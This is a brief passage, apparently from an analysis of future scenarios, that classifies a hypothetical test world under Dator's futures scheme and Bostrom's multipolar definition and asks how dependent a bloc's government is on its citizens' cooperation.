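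During either process, the test world would still be a growth future in Dator's scheme and multipolar by Bostrom's definition. The world's description does not show whether either process has begun. Finding out would require knowing what a bloc's government would lose if its citizens refused to work, pay taxes or fight.
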